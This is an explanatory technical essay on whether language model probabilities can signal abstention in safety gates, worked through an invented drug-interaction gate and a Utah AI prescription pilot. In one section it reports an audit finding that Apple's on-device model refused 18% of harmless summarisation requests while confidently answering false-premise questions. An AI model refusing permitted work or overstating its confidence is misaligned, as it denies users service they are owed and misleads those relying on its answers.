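# Whether language model output probabilities can express abstention in safety-critical answers

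## Background: answers, confidence and safety gates

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, with higher logits for tokens that fit better as the next one. Normalisation (or softmax) then turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. The software takes the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the software selects a token that marks the end, and the text generated by then is the answer.

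A language model's output probabilities are probabilities of what text comes next, but engineers often read them as how likely the answer is to be right. For example, they may treat a model that puts 0.97 on the word "SAFE" as 97% sure. This reading is least reliable when the model has little basis for any of the available answers, a state we call lack of support. Lack of support differs from having good grounds for several answers at once, although a careful system should hesitate in both cases. Because the probabilities have to sum to one, one answer can get a high probability even when all the answers score poorly.

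### A gate for drug orders

Suppose a hospital's ordering system asks a language model whether a patient can safely take two named drugs together. The model replies with one word. SAFE releases the order, UNSAFE blocks it, and UNKNOWN passes it to a pharmacist. This is a safety gate, a decision point where a model's answer allows or blocks an action. Passing the case to a person or a slower check is called escalation.

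The example is invented, but Utah is already testing something close to it. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals for chronic conditions. The company's proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out an eight-step assessment. The fifth step checks the patient's other medicines and supplements for harmful interactions. If the renewal passes, the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy. Cases that are complex, raise safety concerns or fall outside the guidelines go to a physician.

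In the current first phase of Utah's pilot, a physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined, citing the physician's approval in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In the second phase, physicians will review each renewal shortly after the prescription goes out, and in the third they will review only random samples. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Because a physician authorised every request, that record is weak evidence about how the system would perform without that review.

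The third phase depends heavily on escalation. The department's letter lists the triggers: a case outside established guidelines, clinical complexity, and conflicting information. These are all properties of the case. A pair of drugs that hardly appears in the model's training data may not look complex or conflicting, so the model's output would have to contain some sign of that gap in the data.

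### Abstention and refusal

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" whenever a model declines to answer and groups the reasons into three: the question may be unanswerable, the model may be too unsure of its answer, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. For a safety gate, it is better to reserve "abstention" for cases where the basis for an answer is insufficient, and to call the third group "refusal".

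In the drug example, UNKNOWN is an abstention. A reply that the model cannot discuss medication is a refusal, and the model might give it even for the best-documented drug pair in the formulary. Both replies send the order to the pharmacist, so a hospital that only counts escalations could mistake a model that refuses to discuss medication for one that abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

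A language model can fail at refusal and abstention in separate ways. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the language model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple lets outside developers use on its devices. They asked it 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about a property of something that does not exist. The model abstained or challenged the premise 31% of the time. In the other 69% it gave an answer and rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Yet it refused 18% of 310 harmless requests to summarise a text, while three openly available models of similar size refused none. Switching on Apple's more permissive guardrail setting changed the outcome for one item in 304. The model therefore refused too much and abstained too little, and the permissive setting corrected neither problem. Because the audit covers a single small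 model, it does not show how often such separate failures occur.

### Three actions, two thresholds

The classic rule for when the gate should escalate comes from pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for a classifier that may decline to classify. In its simplest form, the rule treats all errors as equally bad, and the classifier declines whenever its highest class probability falls below a fixed threshold. Drug orders need a version that weights errors by their severity, because releasing a dangerous combination is far worse than blocking a harmless one.

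Let p be the probability that the pair is safe, given everything known about it. Put the loss at 100 for releasing an unsafe order, 5 for blocking a safe one and 1 for taking up a pharmacist's time, with no loss for a correct release or a correct block. The expected losses are then:

- release: 100 × (1 − p)
- block: 5 × p
- escalate: 1, whatever p is

Releasing has an expected loss no higher than escalating when 100 × (1 − p) ≤ 1, or p ≥ 0.99, and blocking does when 5 × p ≤ 1, or p ≤ 0.20. Between 0.20 and 0.99, escalating to the pharmacist has the lowest expected loss.

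| P(safe) | Loss if released | Loss if blocked | Loss if escalated | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1 | release |
| 0.97 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1 | escalate |
| 0.50 | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | escalate |
| 0.10 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | block |

The row for 0.97 shows how having a pharmacist changes the decision. Without one, the gate would release a pair at 0.97, because releasing costs less than blocking above about 0.952. With one, escalating that pair costs less than releasing it. At the break-even point, releasing and blocking each cost about 4.76, which is the ceiling on what escalation can cost and still be worth using. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the same thresholds and ceiling in general form. The costs are a policy choice. If a pharmacist's check cost 3 instead of 1, the gate would release at 0.97 or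 above and block at 0.60 or below.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is clear which side of a threshold it is on. For example, a gate with a threshold of 0.99 treats 0.995 and 0.9999 the same, but it does require that answers given a probability of 0.99 be correct 99% of the time.

### What the rule takes for granted

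The derivation assumes that p is correct. Hu states this assumption explicitly and concedes that it may never hold in practice, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says it is impossible to know these probabilities exactly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections.

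In the drug gate, the harm from errors in the model's probabilities depends on which drug pairs they affect. Suppose that 90% of the pairs involving drugs released after the model's training data ended turn out to be safe. Someone who knew only this would put p at 0.90 for such a pair. The average loss would then be 10 for releasing the order, 4.5 for blocking it and 1 for escalating it, so the rule would correctly send the pair to the pharmacist. Now suppose that the model gives 0.995, perhaps because "SAFE" is the usual end to questions phrased this way. The gate computes an expected loss of 0.5 and releases the order, although the true average loss is 10. The rule can't detect this error, so it protects the patient only if the model's probability falls below 0.99 when the model has no basis for its answer.

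Even a perfectly calibrated probability would not always fall that far. If 998 in 1,000 pairs with new drugs were safe, that base rate alone would justify p = 0.998 for a pair about which nothing else was known, and the rule would release the answer. Chow's rule minimises expected loss, whether or not the probability reflects any knowledge of the particular case. A hospital that wants a pharmacist to see every unfamiliar pair therefore has to require that separately.

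*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to decline to answer. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of cases, for example because the classes overlap there. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike anything in the training data. A question about two drugs with contradictory trial results calls for ambiguity rejection, while one about a newly approved drug calls for novelty rejection. Chow's work concerns ambiguity rejection. Even so, it is common to use one score for both types. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), for example, draws the same distinction and then uses the largest class probability as its score for rejecting.

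The decision to abstain can also be made at different points. A separate filter can inspect the drug names before they reach the model, a threshold can be applied afterwards to the model's probability for SAFE, or the model can have UNKNOWN as one more possible output. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate filter typically handles only novelty, since it ignores the model's own mistakes, and that a threshold placed after the model is only as good as its confidence measure. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that, for one standard loss function, the optimal decision to decline depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, which cannot be determined from the model's probabilities alone.

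### Ten cases

To check whether a confidence signal is good enough, a hospital could look up the correct answers for ten drug pairs that the model labeled SAFE or UNSAFE with some confidence. Suppose two of the pairs involve drugs unfamiliar to the model.

| Pairs | Familiar? | Confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | 0.8 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | 0 of 1 |
| 6–8 | yes | 0.6 | 3 of 3 |
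| 9 | yes | 0.6 | 0 of 1 |
| 10 | no | 0.6 | 0 of 1 |

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. The usual summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the n cases into K bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{n_1\,|a_1 - c_1| + n_2\,|a_2 - c_2| + \dots + n_K\,|a_K - c_K|}{n}$$

Here n₁ is the number of cases in the first bin, a₁ is the share of those cases answered correctly, and c₁ is their average confidence. The other bins use the same notation. Of the five answers at 0.8, four are right, and of the five at 0.6, three are right. Accuracy equals average confidence in both bins, so the ECE is zero and the signal is perfect by this measure.

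Ranking is a separate property, measured by the AUROC. This is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 of them, lower in 3 and equal in 10, so the AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or about 0.62, which is modestly better than guessing.

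Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Answering every case gives 100% coverage and 30% risk. Answering only at a confidence of 0.8 lowers coverage to 50% and risk to 20%, and the one remaining error is on an unfamiliar pair.

Now look at the two unfamiliar pairs alone. Their average confidence is 0.7, and neither answer is right. The eight familiar pairs also average 0.7, and seven of those answers are right. As a detector of unfamiliarity the signal has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Its perfect calibration came from mixing familiar cases, where it was too low, with unfamiliar ones, where it was much too high. Had the hospital simply escalated the two unfamiliar pairs, it would have had 80% coverage at a risk of 12.5%, better on both counts than the threshold at 0.8. (The confidences in the table are low so that ten cases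 suffice. To tell a true 0.99 from 0.97 takes several hundred.)

Real models show much the same thing with larger numbers. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found models overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. In *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions rooted in many languages and cultures, most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. Confidence can also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. For Apple's model, Pandey and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.47 on factual questions, with an average stated confidence of 98.8 out of 100. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) generally found no clear separation between models' confidence in right and wrong answers.

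There is some evidence, however, that models' stated confidence can drop when a question seems to call for a guess. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), models facing unknowable questions tended to state 25% confidence, the floor for "I don't know", even though they were right far more often than that. A question about an unfamiliar drug pair may not seem to call for a guess, since it has the same form as many answerable questions.

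### Six signals

A gate can take its confidence from several places.

- Token confidence is the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, such as 0.97 for SAFE.
- Verbalised confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, either as a number or as a phrase from a scale like the one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which runs in ten steps from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
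- P(True) is the probability of the word "true" when a further prompt shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct.
- Agreement between samples is the degree to which repeated random runs on the same question arrive at the same answer.
- Raw logits are the scores before normalisation, which retain an overall level that the probabilities lose.
- Internal states are the numbers that the network computes on its way to the logits, on which researchers can train a small classifier, a probe, to predict whether the answer will be right.

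Not every gate can use all six. Apple's interface withholds the model's probabilities from developers, so Pandey and colleagues could use only the text. On trivia questions, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.53, while agreement among five samples reached 0.75. When they made the system abstain wherever samples disagreed, confident answers to false-premise questions fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43% to 83%. This method requires several runs per question and leaves more questions unanswered, and it misses mistakes that the model repeats in every run. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that probes calibrated on one kind of task do not reliably stay calibrated on others, which matters for any gate that will handle questions about new drugs.

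## What normalisation removes, and what it leaves

The hospital's gate releases an order when the probability of SAFE reaches 0.99. Suppose SAFE and UNSAFE are the only answers, and a drug pair gets logits of 2 and −3. Exponentiating them gives 7.389 and 0.050, and dividing 7.389 by the total of 7.439 gives SAFE a probability of 0.993. A second pair gets logits of 12 and 7. The exponentials are 162,755 and 1,097, and SAFE again has a probability of 0.993. The gate releases both orders, although both logits are ten points lower for the first pair than for the second.

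### The lost constant

The two pairs get the same probability because adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which then cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{e^{z_1 + c} + \dots + e^{z_n + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_i}}{e^c\,(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_n})} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_n}}$$

Softmax therefore depends only on the gaps between logits. With two answers, a gap of 4.6 in favour of SAFE gives it a probability above 0.99, however low both logits are. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language models choose software tools, proves that two sets of logits with the same probabilities can differ only by a constant added to every logit, so softmax loses only that constant. Anyone who has the full list of probabilities can recover the gap between any two logits by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

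In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to reduce the error that compression introduces. The last layer of a language model holds one row of numbers per token, and a token's logit is the product of its row and the model's internal state. The researchers subtract the same vector from every row before compressing the layer to four bits per number. This leaves the uncompressed model's predictions unchanged. For one model, Phi-4-mini, it reduces the compressed version's deviation from those predictions by 63 to 73%, depending on the compression method.

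Their trick also shows how loosely the level of the logits is tied to a model's behaviour. It subtracts an amount that depends on the internal state, so the shift differs from question to question. Two versions of a model can therefore give identical probabilities for every question but have high logits on different questions. Ordinary training doesn't directly determine the level, because such a shift leaves the training loss unchanged, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) notes. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that the level nonetheless reflects how much evidence the training data contained, but only measurement can show whether it does.

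(Some models, including Gemma 4, squeeze their logits through a curve before the softmax. A constant added before the squeeze does change the probabilities, so the proof applies only to the scores that enter the softmax itself.)

### Why temperature scaling doesn't help

Engineers often correct overconfident probabilities by temperature scaling, the method that Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger recommend in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). This method divides every logit by a number T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on questions with known answers. With T = 2, the first drug pair's logits become 1 and −1.5, and the second pair's become 6 and 3.5. SAFE falls to 0.92 for both pairs, so the gate now escalates them.

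No other value of T would separate them, because dividing the logits by T turns the shared constant c into c/T, which is still shared and cancels. An engineer could make the same correction without the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so the result contains no information that the probabilities lacked. With two answers, using one T for all cases doesn't change the ranking of drug pairs, because it shrinks every gap between the two logits in the same proportion. A hospital could vary T by case, but it would need another signal to identify the unfamiliar cases.

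### Conflict and ignorance

A 50/50 split can reflect conflict or ignorance. If two good trials contradict each other, SAFE and UNSAFE may both score 12. If the model has no information about either drug, both may score −8. The two pairs of logits differ only by a constant, so they give the same probabilities. The gate escalates either way, since 0.5 lies between its thresholds of 0.20 and 0.99, but the pharmacist cannot tell from the probabilities whether to weigh the trials or find out whether any exist.

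More seriously, a model that lacks the information to answer may not produce a tie. If the wording of the question alone puts the logit for SAFE five points ahead, the gate receives a probability of 0.993. An engineer who looks for ties to detect missing information will miss these cases, which are the ones that do harm.

Software can also create ties between answers. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses language models to simulate survey answers from different countries. Its procedure requests the 20 most probable first tokens, keeps the valid answer letters and rescales their probabilities. If no letter has a usable probability, the procedure records an even split among the options. This makes a case where the model was about to write something else look like one where it gave every option equal probability.

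### Three operations called normalisation

A real model's softmax covers its whole vocabulary, not just SAFE and UNSAFE. Suppose the exponentiated logits of all the other tokens add up to 230. For the first drug pair, SAFE then has a probability of 0.031 and the other tokens share 0.969. For the second, SAFE has 0.992 and the other tokens share about 0.001. The two pairs that looked identical now differ because the other tokens' logits are the same in both cases. Softmax over the vocabulary therefore removes a constant added to every logit but preserves a change to only the SAFE and UNSAFE logits.

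Two other operations, also called normalisation, can remove that difference. They are easy to confuse with softmax and with each other.

| Operation | When it happens | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the vocabulary | whenever the model computes a token | the constant shared by all logits |
| Masking by an output format | before the software picks a token | every token that the format forbids |
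| Rescaling over the options | after the model has run | the probability of everything unlisted |

Masking is how software guarantees that a reply fits a format, such as a form field that accepts only SAFE or UNSAFE. As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines it, the software adds minus infinity to the logit of every forbidden token, which gives that token a probability of zero. The permitted tokens then share the whole probability. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the new probability of a permitted token t as

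$$q(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\alpha}$$

where p(t) is its probability before masking and α, the feasible mass, is the total that the model gave to permitted tokens. They show that the distortion, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities, is log(1/α). It is zero when the model would have kept to the format anyway. For the first drug pair, where α is 0.031, it is about 3.5. The guarantee covers only what the software can write, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) stresses, and not what the model prefers.

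Masking one token at a time can also change which answer is selected. Suppose a model's tokeniser splits UNSAFE and UNKNOWN into two tokens each, both starting with UN. The model gives SAFE a probability of 0.30, UNKNOWN 0.55, UNSAFE 0.05 and other text 0.10, so the first token UN has 0.60. If the format permits only SAFE and UNSAFE, the mask leaves SAFE with 0.30/0.90, or 0.33, and UN with 0.67. Once the software has written UN, the only permitted ending is SAFE. A gate that acts on the written word would then block the order, even though most of UN's probability came from UNKNOWN. If the software had compared the complete permitted answers instead, SAFE would have had 0.30/0.35, or 0.86. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves more generally that masked sampling need not match the model's probabilities given a valid whole answer.

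Rescaling over the options changes the reported probabilities but not the model's output. Suppose the model assigns 0.03 to SAFE and 0.002 to UNSAFE. Dividing each by their total, 0.032, gives option probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. The report then omits the off-option mass, which is the remaining 0.968 of the original probability. This gate would still escalate at 0.94, but if UNSAFE had received 0.0002, SAFE would have been rescaled to 0.993 and the gate would have released an order based on an answer the model had a 3% chance of writing.

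Unlike the constant that softmax removes, off-option mass can be read from the output probabilities, but many researchers routinely discard it. In *MoVa*, for example, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) have language models mark whether a text involves a given moral value. They measure the model's certainty by rescaling the probabilities of the digits 0 and 1 whenever both appear among the top tokens.

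Normalising over the answer options can weaken even a study of abstention. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. One prompt allowed the model to abstain and asked for a confidence figure. Another required a single letter from A to E, and Ortiz rescaled the probabilities of those five letters to sum to one. When Ortiz cut the number of video frames from 18 to 6, median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and the letter probabilities responded even less. Ortiz concludes that the fault lies in the model's representations and not just in how it reports its confidence. The measurement doesn't establish this, because the rescaled probabilities can't show whether the model has moved probability away from all five letters. As Ortiz concedes, six frames may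 also be enough to answer many of the questions.

### What off-option mass measures

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that off-option mass is not simply the probability that the model has no answer. The prompt quotes a multiple-choice reading question, including its closing instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The model must then forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly if they saw only a short note about the passage, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

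In 120 trials with Qwen3-4B, those five numbers had a median total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but rescaling still turned them into a complete forecast. In a larger test on 240 passages, forecasts from three Qwen3 models had an average AUROC of 0.49 for predicting which questions a reader would get right, which is no better than guessing.

The permitted numbers received little probability because the model had started answering the quoted question first, not because of ignorance. In 118 of the 120 trials, the most probable token was an answer letter. When Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted instruction, a letter was no longer the most probable token on any of the three Qwen3 models. When they kept it and began the reply for the model with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median mass on the numbers rose above one half on all nine models they tried, and the Qwen3 models' average AUROC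 rose to 0.62. On two other models, much of the missing probability was on a space or a line break that the prompt's template had left out. Even with these changes, the forecasts' squared error was slightly higher than that of a constant 50% forecast.

A low mass doesn't prove that the rescaled score is useless, either. Guo and colleagues also tested the P(True) measure in lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating uncertainty. On trivia questions, "True" and "False" together held a median of less than a ten-millionth of the probability on each Qwen3 model. The library's score, which uses "True" alone, had an AUROC of 0.47 for ranking right answers above wrong ones. Rescaling "True" against "False" raised it to 0.86, so the same operation that destroyed information in the drug example produced a good ranking here. The relative probability of the two words carried the useful information,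 while the probability of "True" alone mostly reflected how likely the model was to use that word at all.

For the drug gate, an off-option mass of 0.968 is a reason to check which tokens received that probability. Much of it might be on "Based" or "The", which only means that the model was going to write a sentence. It might be on "I", which could begin "I have no information on this drug" or "I would call this safe". Guo and colleagues recommend checking the most probable token and reading what the model writes when nothing restricts it, and they treat a median mass on the options below one half as a warning. A hospital could escalate every order below that level, but this would send the pharmacist many cases where the prompt was at fault. The hospital would also need access to the probabilities of tokens it specifies, which some providers withhold.

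Reddy and colleagues give a similar diagnosis for masking, where the feasible mass is often low because the model is more likely to start a sentence than open a bracket. They propose letting the model draft its answer freely and applying the mask only to a second, final version. On a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the share of correct and well-formed answers from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model. Drafting wouldn't help if the format permits only SAFE and UNSAFE, though, because a model that had just written that it knew nothing about the drug would still have to pick one.

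### Adding UNKNOWN

Output probabilities can express abstention when the format permits a third answer, as the two drug pairs show when UNKNOWN gets a logit of 1. Some people argue that they can't express it at all because probabilities sum to one, but this holds only when SAFE and UNSAFE are the only permitted answers.

| | SAFE logit | UNSAFE logit | UNKNOWN logit | P(SAFE) | P(UNKNOWN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
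| Weak support | 2 | −3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Strong support | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.00002 |
| Strong support, UNKNOWN shifted too | 12 | 7 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With the UNKNOWN logit at 1, the gate escalates the weak pair and releases the strong one. Any UNKNOWN logit between about −3.7 and 6.3 would have the same effect. But SAFE is still the most probable word for the weak pair, so a gate that acts on the word the model writes, with no threshold on its probability, would usually or always release that order. A gate that rescales over SAFE and UNSAFE afterwards would do the same, because rescaling restores the 0.993.

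The last row shows how the remedy can fail. If UNKNOWN's logit rises by ten along with the others, the gaps between the logits are the same as for the weak pair, and so are the probabilities. For UNKNOWN to work, its score has to rise relative to SAFE's when support is weak. The gap between these two scores is sometimes called the commit–abstain margin, and softmax does not guarantee that it will change in this way. For example, a prompt that lists all three words may well make all three more likely as the next token, regardless of what the model has learned about the drugs.

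There is also evidence that an UNKNOWN option attracts answers for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports the effect of adding "Unknown" to the options of several benchmarks. On a test of formal deduction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 78.4% of the time without the option. With it, the model chose "Unknown" on 42.4% of the questions. It had been wrong on only 21.6%, so on at least a fifth of all the questions it replaced a correct answer with "Unknown". After tests with a synonym and a random word in place of "Unknown", the paper concludes that the presence of an extra option triggered the abstentions, not its meaning. The effect was much smaller on tests of knowledge. On medical exam questions, where the model had been right 94.2% of the time, it chose "Unknown" for only 0.6%. A drug gate looks more like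 the medical exam, but a hospital would have to check this on its own questions, for example by swapping UNKNOWN for a meaningless word and counting how often the model picks it.

A closed answer set excludes abstention because every permitted reply commits the model to an answer. A middling probability for SAFE can reflect conflicting evidence as easily as a lack of evidence. An open set, which includes UNKNOWN or allows free text, makes abstention possible, and the model's probabilities can then express it as well as they express any other answer. Whether they do so when evidence is lacking depends on the model and the prompt.

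### Keeping support apart from preference

If a model expresses lack of support as the probability of UNKNOWN, that probability must share a total of one with the probabilities of the other answers. Several older statistical approaches avoid this by recording how much evidence there is separately from which answer it supports. The table shows how each approach would represent conflicting evidence and a lack of evidence about a drug pair.

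| Representation | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability of SAFE | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dirichlet parameters for SAFE and UNSAFE | 50 and 50 | 1 and 1 |
| Dempster–Shafer mass on SAFE, UNSAFE, either | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Range for the probability of SAFE | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0 to 1 |
| "Good evidence that it is safe?" "That it is unsafe?" | yes, yes | no, no |

A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about the probabilities themselves and has one positive parameter per answer. Each parameter's share of the total is the average probability of that answer, and the total reflects the amount of evidence. With parameters of 1 and 1, every value for the probability of SAFE is equally likely. With 50 and 50, about 95% of the distribution lies between 0.40 and 0.60.

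*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proves that softmax already has a similar form, in which the exponentiated logits act as evidence and are divided by their total. Under this interpretation, the total is 7.4 for the first drug pair and 163,851 for the second. But ordinary training fits only the ratios, so something else in training must make the total meaningful. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir did this by training a network to output the evidence directly and penalising evidence for wrong classes.

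Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, obtain the Dirichlet total from disagreement among a model's predictions. They run a language model many times, with varied prompts or weights, and train a second copy to reproduce the spread of its predictions in a single run. A copy with an ordinary softmax learns only the average prediction, but one with Dirichlet outputs can also learn how much the predictions vary. They note that pulling uncertain cases towards parameters of 1 for every answer also pulls the average towards an even split, so the copy can no longer represent a preference backed by little evidence. Controlling only the total avoids this.

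Chow's rule would not use the extra number. Parameters of 199 and 1 give the same average for SAFE, 0.995, as parameters of 1.99 and 0.01, so the rule releases both. The hospital could send the second case to a pharmacist by also setting a minimum for the parameters' total.

Dempster–Shafer theory comes from Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) and Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). It still distributes a total mass of one, but some of that mass can go to sets of answers. Mass on "SAFE or UNSAFE" commits to neither. The belief in SAFE is the mass on SAFE alone, and its plausibility is all the mass except that on UNSAFE. In the table, SAFE has a belief of 0.49 and a plausibility of 0.51 under conflict, and a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 under ignorance. Sensoy and colleagues connect this to the Dirichlet distribution. They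 subtract 1 from each parameter, divide by the sum of the original parameters to get the mass on each answer, and assign the rest to "any of these". Parameters of 50 and 50 therefore become masses of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.

Dempster's rule, which the theory uses to combine two sources, also has a normalisation problem. It discards contradictory combinations and rescales what remains. In Zadeh's well-known example, one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. They agree only on the tumour, which has a combined mass of 0.0001, and rescaling raises that to 1. A system that combines sources this way has to report the discarded mass, here 0.9999, for the same reason that the drug gate has to report off-option mass.

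Ranges of probability, which Walley develops in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), fit most easily into the gate's existing rule. The gate releases an order only if the whole range for SAFE is at or above 0.99, blocks it only if the whole range is at or below 0.20, and otherwise escalates it to the pharmacist. A pair with a range from 0.30 to 0.999 is therefore escalated, even if the model's single best estimate would have been 0.995. It is hard to find a range that reflects the real uncertainty. Repeated runs with different prompts could produce a range, but it will be too narrow wherever every run makes the same mistake.

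Separate yes/no judgements need no new mathematics. In *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of three statements an image supports. When the model judged each statement separately and they took the strongest "true", the answer was right for 94.4% of 500 images. When the model saw all three together and was told that exactly one was supported, it was right for 95.0%, a difference of three images. For a photograph of a rice and meat dish, the separate scores imply probabilities of 0.994 that it showed Middle Eastern cuisine and 0.990 that it showed Indian cuisine. Normalising the two scores so that the probabilities sum to one would have given 0.62 and 0.38, hiding the high probability the model gave to both descriptions. Forcing a choice was reasonable in this competition because it guaranteed one correct statement per image, but Pasa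 and colleagues note that the method depends on that guarantee.

In the drug gate, the two questions would have to be about evidence. "Is this combination safe?" and "Is it unsafe?" have opposite answers, so coherent probabilities for them sum to one, and the gate still has no way to show that evidence is missing. "Is there good evidence that it is safe?" and "Is there good evidence that it is unsafe?" can both be answered no. However, each of these is still a forced choice between two words, with its own softmax and off-option mass. A model that knows nothing about a drug may also be just as wrong about whether evidence exists.

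## Measurements of scores before normalisation

A drug pair with logits of 2 and −3 has the same probabilities after softmax as one with logits of 12 and 7. A hospital that runs its own model can read the logits and see that the first pair's are ten points lower. It should escalate that pair only if low logits mean that the model has little basis for an answer. Two methods from 2025, LogTokU and Semantic Energy, rest on that assumption. Huan Ma of Tianjin University is the first author of both papers.

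### LogTokU

Ma and colleagues compare two questions. The first appears three times in a model's training data, with a different answer each time. The second appears 3,000 times, with the same three answers repeated. After normalisation, the probability looks split three ways for both questions, but Ma and colleagues expect the second to have higher logits because each appearance adds evidence for the answer it contains. They try to measure that evidence in a single run with LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty).

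At each token, the method takes the K largest logits and uses them as the parameters α₁ to α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, whose total α₀ stands for the amount of evidence. It then computes two uncertainties:

$$AU = \sum_{k} s_k\left(\psi(\alpha_0+1) - \psi(\alpha_k+1)\right) \qquad EU = \frac{K}{\alpha_0 + K}$$

Here s_k is α_k/α₀, the share of the evidence that belongs to token k. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when the top candidates have about equal scores, and epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when those scores have a low total. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and the difference between its values at two whole numbers is a sum of fractions.

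With K = 2 and logits of 6 and 1, α₀ is 7. Then ψ(8) − ψ(7) is 1/7, and ψ(8) − ψ(2) is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7, or 1.593. AU is 6/7 × 1/7 + 1/7 × 1.593 = 0.35, and EU is 2/(7 + 2) = 0.22. The table gives an invented example of each of the four cases that Ma and colleagues distinguish, with softmax computed over only the two tokens in each example.

| Case | Logits | Softmax, first token | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
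| "I do not know" | 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| "Lack knowledge, but I suggest" | 6 and 1 | 0.993 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| "I am sure" | 24 and 1 | above 0.999 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| "I know more than one answer" | 20 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

Softmax gives a probability of 0.50 both when the model does not know the answer and when it knows more than one, but epistemic uncertainty (EU) differs by a factor of seven between the two cases. The second case is common in ordinary text. When Ma and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model to name a president, its most probable name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377 because the model knew many presidents. In an answer about diabetes, EU and aleatoric uncertainty (AU) were both high where the model recommended chromium. Where it repeated the name of a supplement it had already mentioned, AU was low and EU was high.

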